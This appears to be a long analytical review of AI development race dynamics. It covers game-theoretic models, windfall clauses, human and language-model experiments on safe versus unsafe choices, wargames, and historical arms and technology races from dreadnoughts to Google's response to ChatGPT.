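Their historical examples suggest that information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its own missiles. By 1961, when the United States discovered its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the build-up. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, instead sped up the race. It was public proof that a close rival had moved ahead, and President Eisenhower responded by giving new priority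 to an American satellite programme he had neglected.

These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are a weak test of the model because they were picked to illustrate it. The missile race also does not fit the model well, because the main danger was the size of the arsenals rather than carelessness in building them.

A wide gap can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* cites work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. A very hostile rival with little chance of winning safely may prefer to take more risk. In the paper's own model, however, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

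Developers can also reveal their position in the race by warning people about a danger. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The disclosure alerted the people who had to fix them, but it also showed rivals what Anthropic could build. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can publish proof of a hazard. The lab's rival believes the warning but also takes it as a sign of progress, and may speed up. In the model, the labs with the most valuable leads therefore keep quiet more often.

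Rewarding labs for issuing warnings leads them to issue more, but it can also intensify the race. Over part of the range in Ding's model, doubling a lab's benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so the rival accelerates four times as often. But if a lab benefits only because others fix the problem, its voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident even after accounting for the rival's response.

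### Sharing the winner's gains

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Another way is a windfall clause, in which developers promise that whoever wins will give away a large share of any enormous profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the 2013 model. The winner gives a share *t* of the prize to good causes. Firms may value those causes less than their own profits, so each firm also has a "donation enmity", *w*. This is 0 if the firm likes the donations as much as keeping the money and 1 if it thinks them as bad as a disaster. The promise multiplies enmity between the firms by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *tw*). It also multiplies every firm's payoff by 1 − *tw*, which lowers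 the payoff unless *w* is 0.

This example uses the earlier race, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, and sets *w* to 0.4. Without a clause, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the payoffs are 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the trailing team. If both teams promise about 71 percent of the prize, enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader can choose complete safety. The leader's payoff rises to 0.71 and the trailing team's to 0.57. The leader is better off even after giving away most of its winnings because it is now certain to have some.

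Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain from joining. Their central example has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2. In this example, firms that do not yet know who is ahead would gain from promising the entire prize if *w* is at most about 0.4. Once they know who is ahead, some clause always benefits both firms if *w* is at most 0.5 and the leader would otherwise take some risk. Joining is generally more attractive in more dangerous races. A firm that joined early will seldom want to scrap the clause later, though the leader may want to shrink it.

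The clause is harder to establish and enforce. In the model, it takes effect only if every competitor signs. A winner might also become powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to make it pay.

The model also assumes that the prize can be divided like money, which is reasonable for companies competing for a market. But a share of the profits is less likely to reassure a government that fears domination by a rival, so a windfall clause would probably do less to lower enmity between states than between companies.

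### When the cost of disaster cancels out

In the 2013 model, fear of disaster limits how much safety the teams will give up, but Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that it does not deter states from moving first. His model is a preemption game in which two states can each deploy AGI at any time, and the first to do so takes most or all of the prize.

Call the value of the prize *V*, the chance that the deployed system is safe *p*, and the cost of deploying it *I*. The second mover gets a share *S* of the prize if the system is safe. If it is not, each state suffers a loss of *R*, whichever of them deployed it. The payoffs are:

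- First mover: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*R* − *I*
- Second mover: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*R*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *p*)*R*, appears in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first cancels it, so the advantage of moving first, (1 − 2*S*)*pV* − *I*, does not depend on the size of the disaster.

For example, let *V* be 100, *p* 0.8, *I* 10, *S* 0 and *R* 500. The first mover gets 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, and the second gets −100. Moving first is better by 70, even though its payoff is negative. If *R* is 5,000, the payoffs are −930 and −1,000, and moving first is still better by 70. Tan calls situations like these the "suicide region", because states deploy a system they expect to leave them worse off. He concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs.

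The algebra is correct, but it compares moving first only with moving second and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys yet. Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. But a state that waits in an AI race also avoids disaster as long as its rival waits.

Suppose that waiting together is worth 0, and that if both states try to deploy at once, each is equally likely to be first and only the first bears the loss. With *R* at 500, a state should deploy only if it puts the chance that its rival is about to deploy above 46 percent. With *R* at 5,000, the threshold is 96 percent, so the size of the disaster matters a great deal. Each state will deploy if it is sure the other will, so Tan's race can still happen, but both states could also wait.

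Firms find it harder to keep waiting when they have many competitors, since one impatient firm is enough to end the wait. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, once there are more than a certain number of firms, they race for AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they joined the race, Dziuda explained, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

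The cancellation also requires the chance of disaster to be the same whoever moves first. If a state thinks its own system would be safe 80 percent of the time and its rival's only 70 percent, the advantage of moving first rises from 70 to 120 when *R* is 500, and to 570 when *R* is 5,000. Tan calls the extra amount the "saviour premium". The worse such a state thinks a disaster would be, the more it wants to move first. Two rivals can both reason this way, though at most one can be right that its system is safer.

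Finally, the loss has to fall equally on both states. A regulator could change this by making the first mover post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys a system without independent safety certification. In a revised version of the paper, Tan calculates that in a winner-takes-all race the deposit should be twice *R*, so that the first mover takes account of both states' losses. He accepts that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, but expects smaller deposits to help somewhat. Sharing the prize also works, because being first brings no advantage if the second mover gets half. In the example with *R* at 500, a share of about 48 percent would be enough to align the states' decisions with their joint interest.

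### When racing itself raises the risk

Tan assumes that safety improves with time spent on research, but he compares the two movers at the same moment, so the risk is the same for both. But a state that holds back may give its rival time to be more careful. Suppose the system is safe 80 percent of the time if the state races and wins, but 90 percent of the time if it holds back and lets the rival deploy without hurrying. With the other numbers unchanged, racing is worth 70 − 0.2*R* and holding back is worth −0.1*R*. Holding back is better if *R* is more than 700, or seven times the value of the prize.

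When a state compares racing with restraint, the risk it faces either way cancels out, but the risk added by its own racing does not. People who say that a race is unstoppable because everyone shares the danger are therefore assuming that any one participant's restraint would make little difference to that danger. That could be true of a small developer far behind the leaders, but it is hard to believe of either of the two front-runners.

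In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that can speed up or pause, the risk grows as the more advanced firm's capabilities move further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that the risk comes only from further development, so a firm that stops can keep profiting from what it has already built. In this model, a firm will take another step if the proportional increase in its future profits is greater than the added risk of losing them. For example, if a month's work would raise all later profits by 3 percent, it is worth a 2 percent risk of disaster but not a 4 percent one. When each firm can see immediately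 that the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where the added risk outweighs the gain. When they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Information helps here because it concerns what a rival is doing, whereas in the 2013 model it concerns how capable the rival is. Inspections could reveal both. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while deployment is still far off, but warns that a trailing state that learns its rival is nearly ready may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. Inspectors might reduce that danger if they could confirm that a training run had stopped, without disclosing how far it had got.

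## What repeated-race models and experiments with people show

In the 2013 race model, each team decides once how much care to take. Real developers face that decision again with every product, and they can see some of what their rivals did last time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race made up of many such decisions. Researchers have since used the model to study rewards and penalties, and turned it into a game for paid participants and for language models. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, is an author of the 2019 paper and these later studies, so they are not independent tests of the model's assumptions.

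### A race of a hundred steps

Two companies are racing to dominate a field of AI, which takes *W* development steps. In each round, a company can follow safety procedures, which costs *c* and moves it forward one step, or skip them and move forward *s* steps. The companies also split a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speed. If a company skips the safety procedures, customers find out with probability *q*, in which case it earns nothing that round.

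In the paper's main example, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.5. A company's payoff from one round is then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *qb* + (1 − *q*)*b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 1.8 |
| Unsafe | (1 − *q*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) = 1.2 | (1 − *q*²)*b*/2 = 1.5 |

For instance, a safe company with an unsafe rival gets the whole market, worth 4, if customers find out that the rival is unsafe, and 1.6 if they do not. That averages 2.8, or 1.8 after paying for safety.

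The first company to finish wins a prize, *B*, and companies that finish together split it. But a company that always skips safety has a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. A company that skips safety half the time has half that risk.

In the example, *B* is 10,000 and *W* is 100. Suppose *r* is 60 percent, and one company is always safe while the other never is. The unsafe company finishes in about 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it, and it earns another 1.2 per round from the market. It keeps this only 40 percent of the time, for an average of 60.5. Its safe rival wins no prize and averages 1.8. The same calculation gives the average payoff per round for the other cases:

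| | *r* = 20% | *r* = 60% | *r* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 each | 51 each | 51 each |
| One unsafe: the unsafe company | 121 | 60.5 | 15.1 |
| One unsafe: its safe rival | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Both unsafe | 61.2 each | 30.6 each | 7.7 each |

### Which conduct spreads

In Han and colleagues' model, 100 companies meet in pairs and tend to copy those that earn more, rather than working out their best replies. A company that compares itself with another adopts the other's strategy half the time if they earn the same, and 73 percent of the time if the other earns 10 more per round. Occasionally a company tries a different strategy at random. In the long run, most companies end up using the strategy that spreads most easily.

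In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a risk of 60 percent gives safe players an average payoff of about 26 and unsafe players about 46, so unsafe conduct spreads. At a risk of 90 percent, unsafe players average only about 11, so safe conduct spreads.

When the prize is much larger than the earnings from each round, players earn more if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe when *r* is above 1 − 1/*s* (33 percent in the example), and safety spreads by itself when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*) (78 percent). Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe conduct spreads even though the players would all earn more if they were all safe. Below 33 percent, unsafe conduct spreads and the players earn more from it.

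Some players might start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race this barely helps, because an unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and the copier never catches up. More competitors make the problem worse, since one unsafe player is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five competitors, the range in which unsafe conduct spreads and leaves everyone worse off runs from 33 to 94 percent.

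### Why the same rule can help or harm

If a regulator forced both companies to be safe, their payoffs would rise from 30.6 to 51 at a risk of 60 percent, but fall from 61.2 to 51 at a risk of 20 percent. At 90 percent, regulation would change little, because companies would mostly be safe anyway.

A very long race can even produce too much safety. If *W* is a million, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round, so the market matters far more than the prize. Suppose customers never find out about unsafe conduct and *r* is 40 percent. Two unsafe companies then average 1.2 and two safe ones average 1, but the strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival still spreads. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

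That advice depends on the model's definition of "social welfare" as the average payoff of the racers, which leaves out everyone else a disaster might hurt. In one extension, the safe rival also loses its earnings in a disaster, but this hardly changes the boundaries for a short race because a safe company that falls behind earns little anyway. A regulator who counted harm to the public would want safety at risks well below 33 percent.

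The model also averages payoffs per round, so winning the prize in two-thirds of the time counts as winning one and a half times as much. If companies cared about their total earnings, two safe companies would get 5,100 each in the main example. Two unsafe ones would each get 5,100 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they would never earn more than two safe ones. Averaging per round makes sense for companies that go straight from one product race to the next, but much less sense for a single race to superintelligence.

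### Rewards, penalties and influential players

Companies can also put pressure on each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds safe players that slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. This slows the punisher too. Even a penalty that slows both equally can help, and if it is strong enough to stop both, punishers can displace unsafe players throughout the middle range of risk.

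Other players reward safe rivals by sharing staff or knowledge, which helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the recipient's speed rises by 3 and the giver's falls by 1.5, players who give rewards can displace unsafe ones when the risk is above 44 percent, whereas ordinary safe players can do so only above 78 percent. Givers help safety get established but remain rare, because players who accept rewards without giving any do better.

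Strong penalties that are easy to impose also suppress unsafe conduct when the risk is low and the racers would gain from it, while rewards do not. The paper therefore recommends rewards when the size of the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high. This recommendation again does not account for the public. If the unknown risk includes a catastrophe for people outside the race, too little restraint could do far more harm than too much.

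In these models, every player is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places players in networks. Giving every player the same small number of neighbours makes almost no difference to how often they act unsafely. Unsafe conduct is much less common in networks where a few players have many connections. This holds at almost all levels of risk, including some where the players would gain from acting unsafely.

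One plausible reason is that many neighbours copy a well-connected player, so it ends up facing rivals that behave as it does. At a risk of 60 percent, a safe player earns 51 against other safe players, while an unsafe player earns only 30.6 against other unsafe ones. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore concentrate on a few influential developers. This approach fits the wider AI industry better than its frontier, where a handful of companies all watch each other and few others imitate them.

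### An experiment with 340 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people play a version of this race. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. A safe choice moved them one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The payoffs for each round were those of the 2019 model with no chance of customers finding out about unsafe choices. Players earned 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe; otherwise, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units,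 worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Participants also received a flat £2, and their total bonus could not exceed £5.

Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

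| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Expected payoff if both are always safe | Expected payoff if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

At the two higher levels, pairs would have earned far more by always choosing safe, but people still chose unsafe more than half the time. The rules made a little cheating very profitable. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who chooses unsafe once against a rival who is always safe wins the whole prize instead of half, with less than a 7 percent chance of a setback.

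Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how they played. Neither prediction held up. The difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups was negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. This group chose the unsafe option more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. But it played months later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

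The main findings come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest is that people responded to their rival's last choice. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Some of this may only reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In the planned type of regression, which allows for such differences, the comparable estimate was about half as large and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

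Fernández Domingos and Han also report that people who were behind chose unsafe more often than people who were ahead. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing unsafe by about 26 percent (p = 0.048). The effect was not significant when the regression left out the player's first choice of the race. It reversed for players who had just chosen unsafe, and a simpler regression that averaged over these situations showed no clear effect of being ahead or behind.

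Imitation of successful strategies does not explain the results well either. With fairly strong imitation, the researchers' evolutionary model predicts unsafe choices about 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk. The model came closer to the observed rates only when they made payoffs matter much less and added more random behaviour.

### How far participants can stand for companies

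A person playing for £2 over 20 minutes has little in common with a company's board or a government. The participants could not negotiate, inspect each other or build a reputation, and they saw their rival's last move immediately. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, while the disasters that worry AI developers could hurt everyone. Only winners could have a setback, so players could also protect themselves by finishing half a step behind, an option with no obvious real-world equivalent.

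The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a company would cut corners. It is better evidence that people will match a rival's risky behaviour even when they would both earn more by being careful. It cannot show that competition makes people more reckless, because it had no comparison group of people without rivals.

Wargames are more realistic in some ways, since players can negotiate, spy and lie. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

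In the games, companies nearly always raced when research was public. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. The leading states often negotiated only near the end of the game, and players frequently broke these hurried agreements, which led to cyberattacks or military conflict. In one typical move, a company signed a treaty not to advance the frontier until safety research was complete, then kept advancing it in secret. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, which left a multipolar world whose safety depended on a separate dice roll for each system. The games that went best usually had years of trust-building and agreements with strict verification.

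The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so it is not surprising that the companies did. The same people also ran the games, judged the results of players' moves and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The games are more useful for showing how an agreement could fail than for estimating how often one would.

### Language models in the same race

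In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race from the human experiment. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, while Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

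Groups with similar averages can still behave differently. When the researchers grouped the races by their sequence of moves, they found 11 common patterns. People used all 11, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. The model almost always chose unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never did when the maximum was high. This fits the payoffs, since 10 percent is the only maximum risk at which two players who always choose unsafe do better than two who always choose safe.

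Telling an AI model to play an executive with the highest appetite for risk instead of the lowest raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. If companies let AI agents make competitive decisions, the wording of the agents' instructions could matter as much as the incentives.

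The study also included races with three to five players, but only for the two small OpenAI models. The 2019 model predicts that unsafe conduct is harder to prevent with more competitors. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither rate rose steadily. This is a weak test, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.

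A model can also make plausible moves without correctly working out their effects. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoffs only 17 percent. The larger models may well do better, but they did not take the same test, so their choices may not show how they weigh speed against safety.

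## How one actor's move brings others after it

In most race models and the experiments based on them, the players are already competing when the game begins. Real races tend to begin when one actor does something that its rivals see or suspect. The rivals work out what they would lose by doing nothing, people inside each of them press for a response, and some rivals respond. The first mover then has to decide how to react. The process can stop at any of these steps. A rival might never notice the move, might conclude that it would lose little by doing nothing, or might respond in some way other than racing.

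Followers usually say that they had no choice. In the two-actor game, a rival's move forces a follower to race if the follower would otherwise have held back. If it would have raced anyway, it chose to race, and the rival's move was only the occasion. Public statements rarely show which happened. The follower's plans and budgets from before the rival's move are better evidence, as is what it did once the threat had shrunk. It also helps to know what happened to others in the same position who did not follow.

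### The security dilemma

A state that arms only to protect itself can leave its neighbours less safe, and they may arm in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Waiting to learn a neighbour's intentions is dangerous when attack is easier and all preparations look alike. A state can protect itself without alarming anyone if defence is easier and the difference is visible.

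Offensive and defensive uses of AI seem hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and a training run looks much the same from outside whatever its purpose. Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

The security dilemma explains races between actors who would rather be left alone. It explains less about races between companies, because a rival's better product takes customers away whatever the rival intended. A company may therefore have to match a rival's move even when it understands the rival's intentions perfectly, and reassurance would not help.

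### How one departure becomes five

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on one person. In his example, each of 100 people in a crowd will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number is zero for the first person, one for the second, two for the third, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, and the others join one by one until all 100 are rioting. But if the second person needs two other rioters instead of one, nobody joins the first.

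The same can happen among AI developers. Suppose five are holding back. For each one that starts racing, every developer still holding back loses 10 units of value in customers, staff and investment. A developer that joins the race avoids those losses but takes on extra danger, which each developer weighs differently.

| Developer | Cost of the extra danger | Starts racing when |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | It likes |
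| B | 5 | One other is racing |
| C | 15 | Two others are racing |
| D | 25 | Three others are racing |
| E | 35 | Four others are racing |

If A leaves, B loses 10 by holding back and only 5 by racing, so it races too. The loss from holding back grows as each actor joins the race, reaching 20 for C, 30 for D and 40 for E, so all five end up racing. If a fine adds 7 to B's cost of racing, making it 12, B holds back when A leaves, and so do C, D and E. The same fine on E would have kept only E out of the race. A regulator with limited powers should therefore worry most about whoever would follow next.

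A false alarm can also start the cascade. Suppose A's cost is 5, like B's, so nobody has a reason to go first. If B wrongly concludes that A is racing, it starts racing itself. A sees this and follows, and then the others do too. When B discovers its mistake, it keeps racing, because it would now lose 40 by stopping alone.

These developers react only to what they have already seen. A developer that looked further ahead might stay because it realised that its departure would lead all the others to leave, giving it no lead. Low thresholds make a cascade more likely once one developer has left, but they can also discourage any developer from leaving first.

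### The dreadnought race

Britain launched the battleship HMS Dreadnought in February 1906. It carried ten heavy guns, where most earlier battleships had four, and its turbines made it about three knots faster. It made every existing battleship obsolete. Britain had the most to lose because it had far more of these than any other country, and Sir Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained that Britain had in effect scrapped its own fleet. Germany could now compete with Britain almost from a fresh start.

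Admiral John Fisher, who pushed through the building of HMS Dreadnought, believed that other navies were about to build the same kind of ship. He had good grounds, because the US Congress had authorised two battleships with only heavy main guns in March 1905, seven months before work began on Dreadnought. Britain could probably choose only whether to lead the change or follow it. Leading gave it a head start of almost three years on Germany, whose first dreadnought entered service in October 1909.

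Dreadnought partly forced Germany's response, because building more ships of the old type would have wasted money. But Germany had decided to challenge Britain at sea before Dreadnought existed, when its navy laws of 1898 and 1900 committed it to a large battle fleet. In 1908 Germany also sped up construction to four large warships a year, a faster pace than it needed to keep its fleet modern.

In early 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building battleships faster than its published programme. The Admiralty asked for six new battleships, while Winston Churchill and other ministers who wanted to save money offered four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the government ordered eight. The secret German dreadnoughts did not exist, as Churchill later wrote. British ministers justified the last four ships partly by citing new building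 in Austria-Hungary and Italy, so the race was already spreading to other countries. It also reached countries that neither the British nor the German fleet threatened. Brazil began building dreadnoughts in 1907, Argentina ordered two in 1910, and Chile followed in 1911.

France was slower. It laid down six battleships of an older design in 1907 and 1908 and did not start its first dreadnought until 1910.

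Such an exchange settles down or escalates depending on how strongly each side responds to the other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist who studied arms races between the world wars, described this with a pair of equations. In a simplified version, one side adds 10 ships and each side then responds to the other's increase with half as many, so the next additions are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. The first side ends with about 13 extra ships and the second with about 7. If each side instead adds 20 percent more than the other just added, the totals grow until one of them runs out of money or changes policy.

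In March 1912 Churchill, by then in charge of the navy, told Parliament that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing plans. Germany added three that year, then changed policy and put its money into the army. In 1913 Admiral Tirpitz, the designer of the German programme, accepted a ratio of roughly 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had about 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany about 17. Germany had decided it could accept being second at sea, which suggests that Britain's earlier building had not forced it to compete so hard. It cared more about keeping up with France and Russia on land, where it thought falling behind would be fatal.

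### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could be split. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a very powerful bomb might be possible. It mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Szilard and other refugees knew how good the German physicists were, and their fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what they knew then. If only Germany had gotten a bomb, the loss would have been close to total.

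In June 1942, when the American atomic bomb project was about to expand to industrial scale, Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, that a bomb would take years. Speer continued to fund only modest research. The Americans did not know that Germany was not close to having a bomb, and they kept building. Their project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion.

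In November 1944 an American team searching captured Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany had no serious atomic bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around that time because its original purpose had gone, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested a bomb in July and used two against Japan in August.

The start of the Manhattan Project is one of the best historical examples of a country being forced to follow a rival, even though the rival, Germany, was making little progress. From late 1944, the US government continued by choice. It was still at war with Japan, and it also faced pressure at home to finish. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that the project would face a relentless investigation if it spent so much and failed.

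The Soviet Union learned of the American atomic bomb project partly through the physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Spies supplied much more information. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The United States, the first mover, reacted within months of the first Soviet atomic test. Most members of an advisory committee led by Robert Oppenheimer opposed building a hydrogen bomb and hoped that American restraint would set an example. President Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950, after advisers told him the Soviets could build one too. There is unusually good evidence of how the Soviets would have responded to restraint. A Soviet group had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, and Andrei Sakharov,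 a leading member, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the Soviets were pursuing the bomb by choice rather than in response to the American programme, and American restraint would have delayed the American bomb without stopping the Soviet one.

Some countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not. Canada took part in the Manhattan Project but never made a weapon of its own. It lost little by holding back because it could count on American protection.

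### The missile gap

The United States raced against a Soviet missile force that was much smaller than it believed. In 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961, after a year of satellite photographs, they estimated that it had between 10 and 25 in place. It actually had 4, because its first missile was so cumbersome that the Soviet government had decided to wait for a better one.

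President Eisenhower had resisted the pressure to respond. In November 1957 an advisory panel urged him to spend tens of billions of dollars more on missiles and shelters, and he rejected most of its advice. Photographs from secret spy flights had made him doubt the alarming estimates, but he could not publish the photographs. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and won the presidency in 1960.

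Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, found within weeks of taking office that the Soviet Union had no lead in missiles. The administration still built far more, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. In a speech that year, McNamara said the country would not have needed so many if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He explained that missiles take years to build, so planners had to prepare for what the Soviet Union might do as well as what it had done.

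That explains some of the build-up. But much of it came after the government knew it was well ahead, when the Air Force and many members of Congress still wanted large numbers of missiles. The Soviet threat forced the United States to guard against future missiles, but domestic politics strongly influenced how many it built.

The Soviet Union reacted in turn. Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because he had few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more than 1,500 intercontinental missiles, so there was now a missile gap in its favor, at least in the number of launchers.

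### A contest that one side left

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Pan Am, a leading American airline, took options on Concorde in June 1963, and President Kennedy announced an American rival the next day. The Soviet Union was also building a supersonic airliner. Supporters of the American plane argued that without it the United States would lose its lead in aviation.

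Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, although the Soviet and European planes had both already flown. The United States lost very little. Airlines operated only 14 Concordes, and Boeing continued to dominate the market with slower planes. The fear of falling behind was sincere but mistaken, though nobody could have been sure of that until the country declined to follow. If every country follows every move its rivals make, none of them can learn which moves were safe to ignore.

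### Google and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced a comparable system, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not made it generally available. In December its executives told staff that Google had more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers. But within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products.

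The Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to show more than 20 new products that year, to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, and to speed up its fairness reviews through a "green lane". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that some employees who tested Bard thought it was not fit to launch, and that one called it "a pathological liar".

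Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, wanted this reaction. On 7 February it launched a version of its search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful model, on 14 March.

Google already had the technology, but ChatGPT made it more willing to risk releasing a product it had been holding back. It is less clear that waiting would have hurt Google. Its search revenue rose by about 8 percent in 2023, but Google had responded by then, so that figure does not show what would have happened otherwise. Its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February, the day after Microsoft's launch. People also noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard that day, so some of the loss was probably a reaction to Google's flawed response rather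 than its delay.

Anthropic behaved like a developer with a threshold for deployment. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began deploying Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. The company avoided starting a race in 2022 but joined after someone else had started one.

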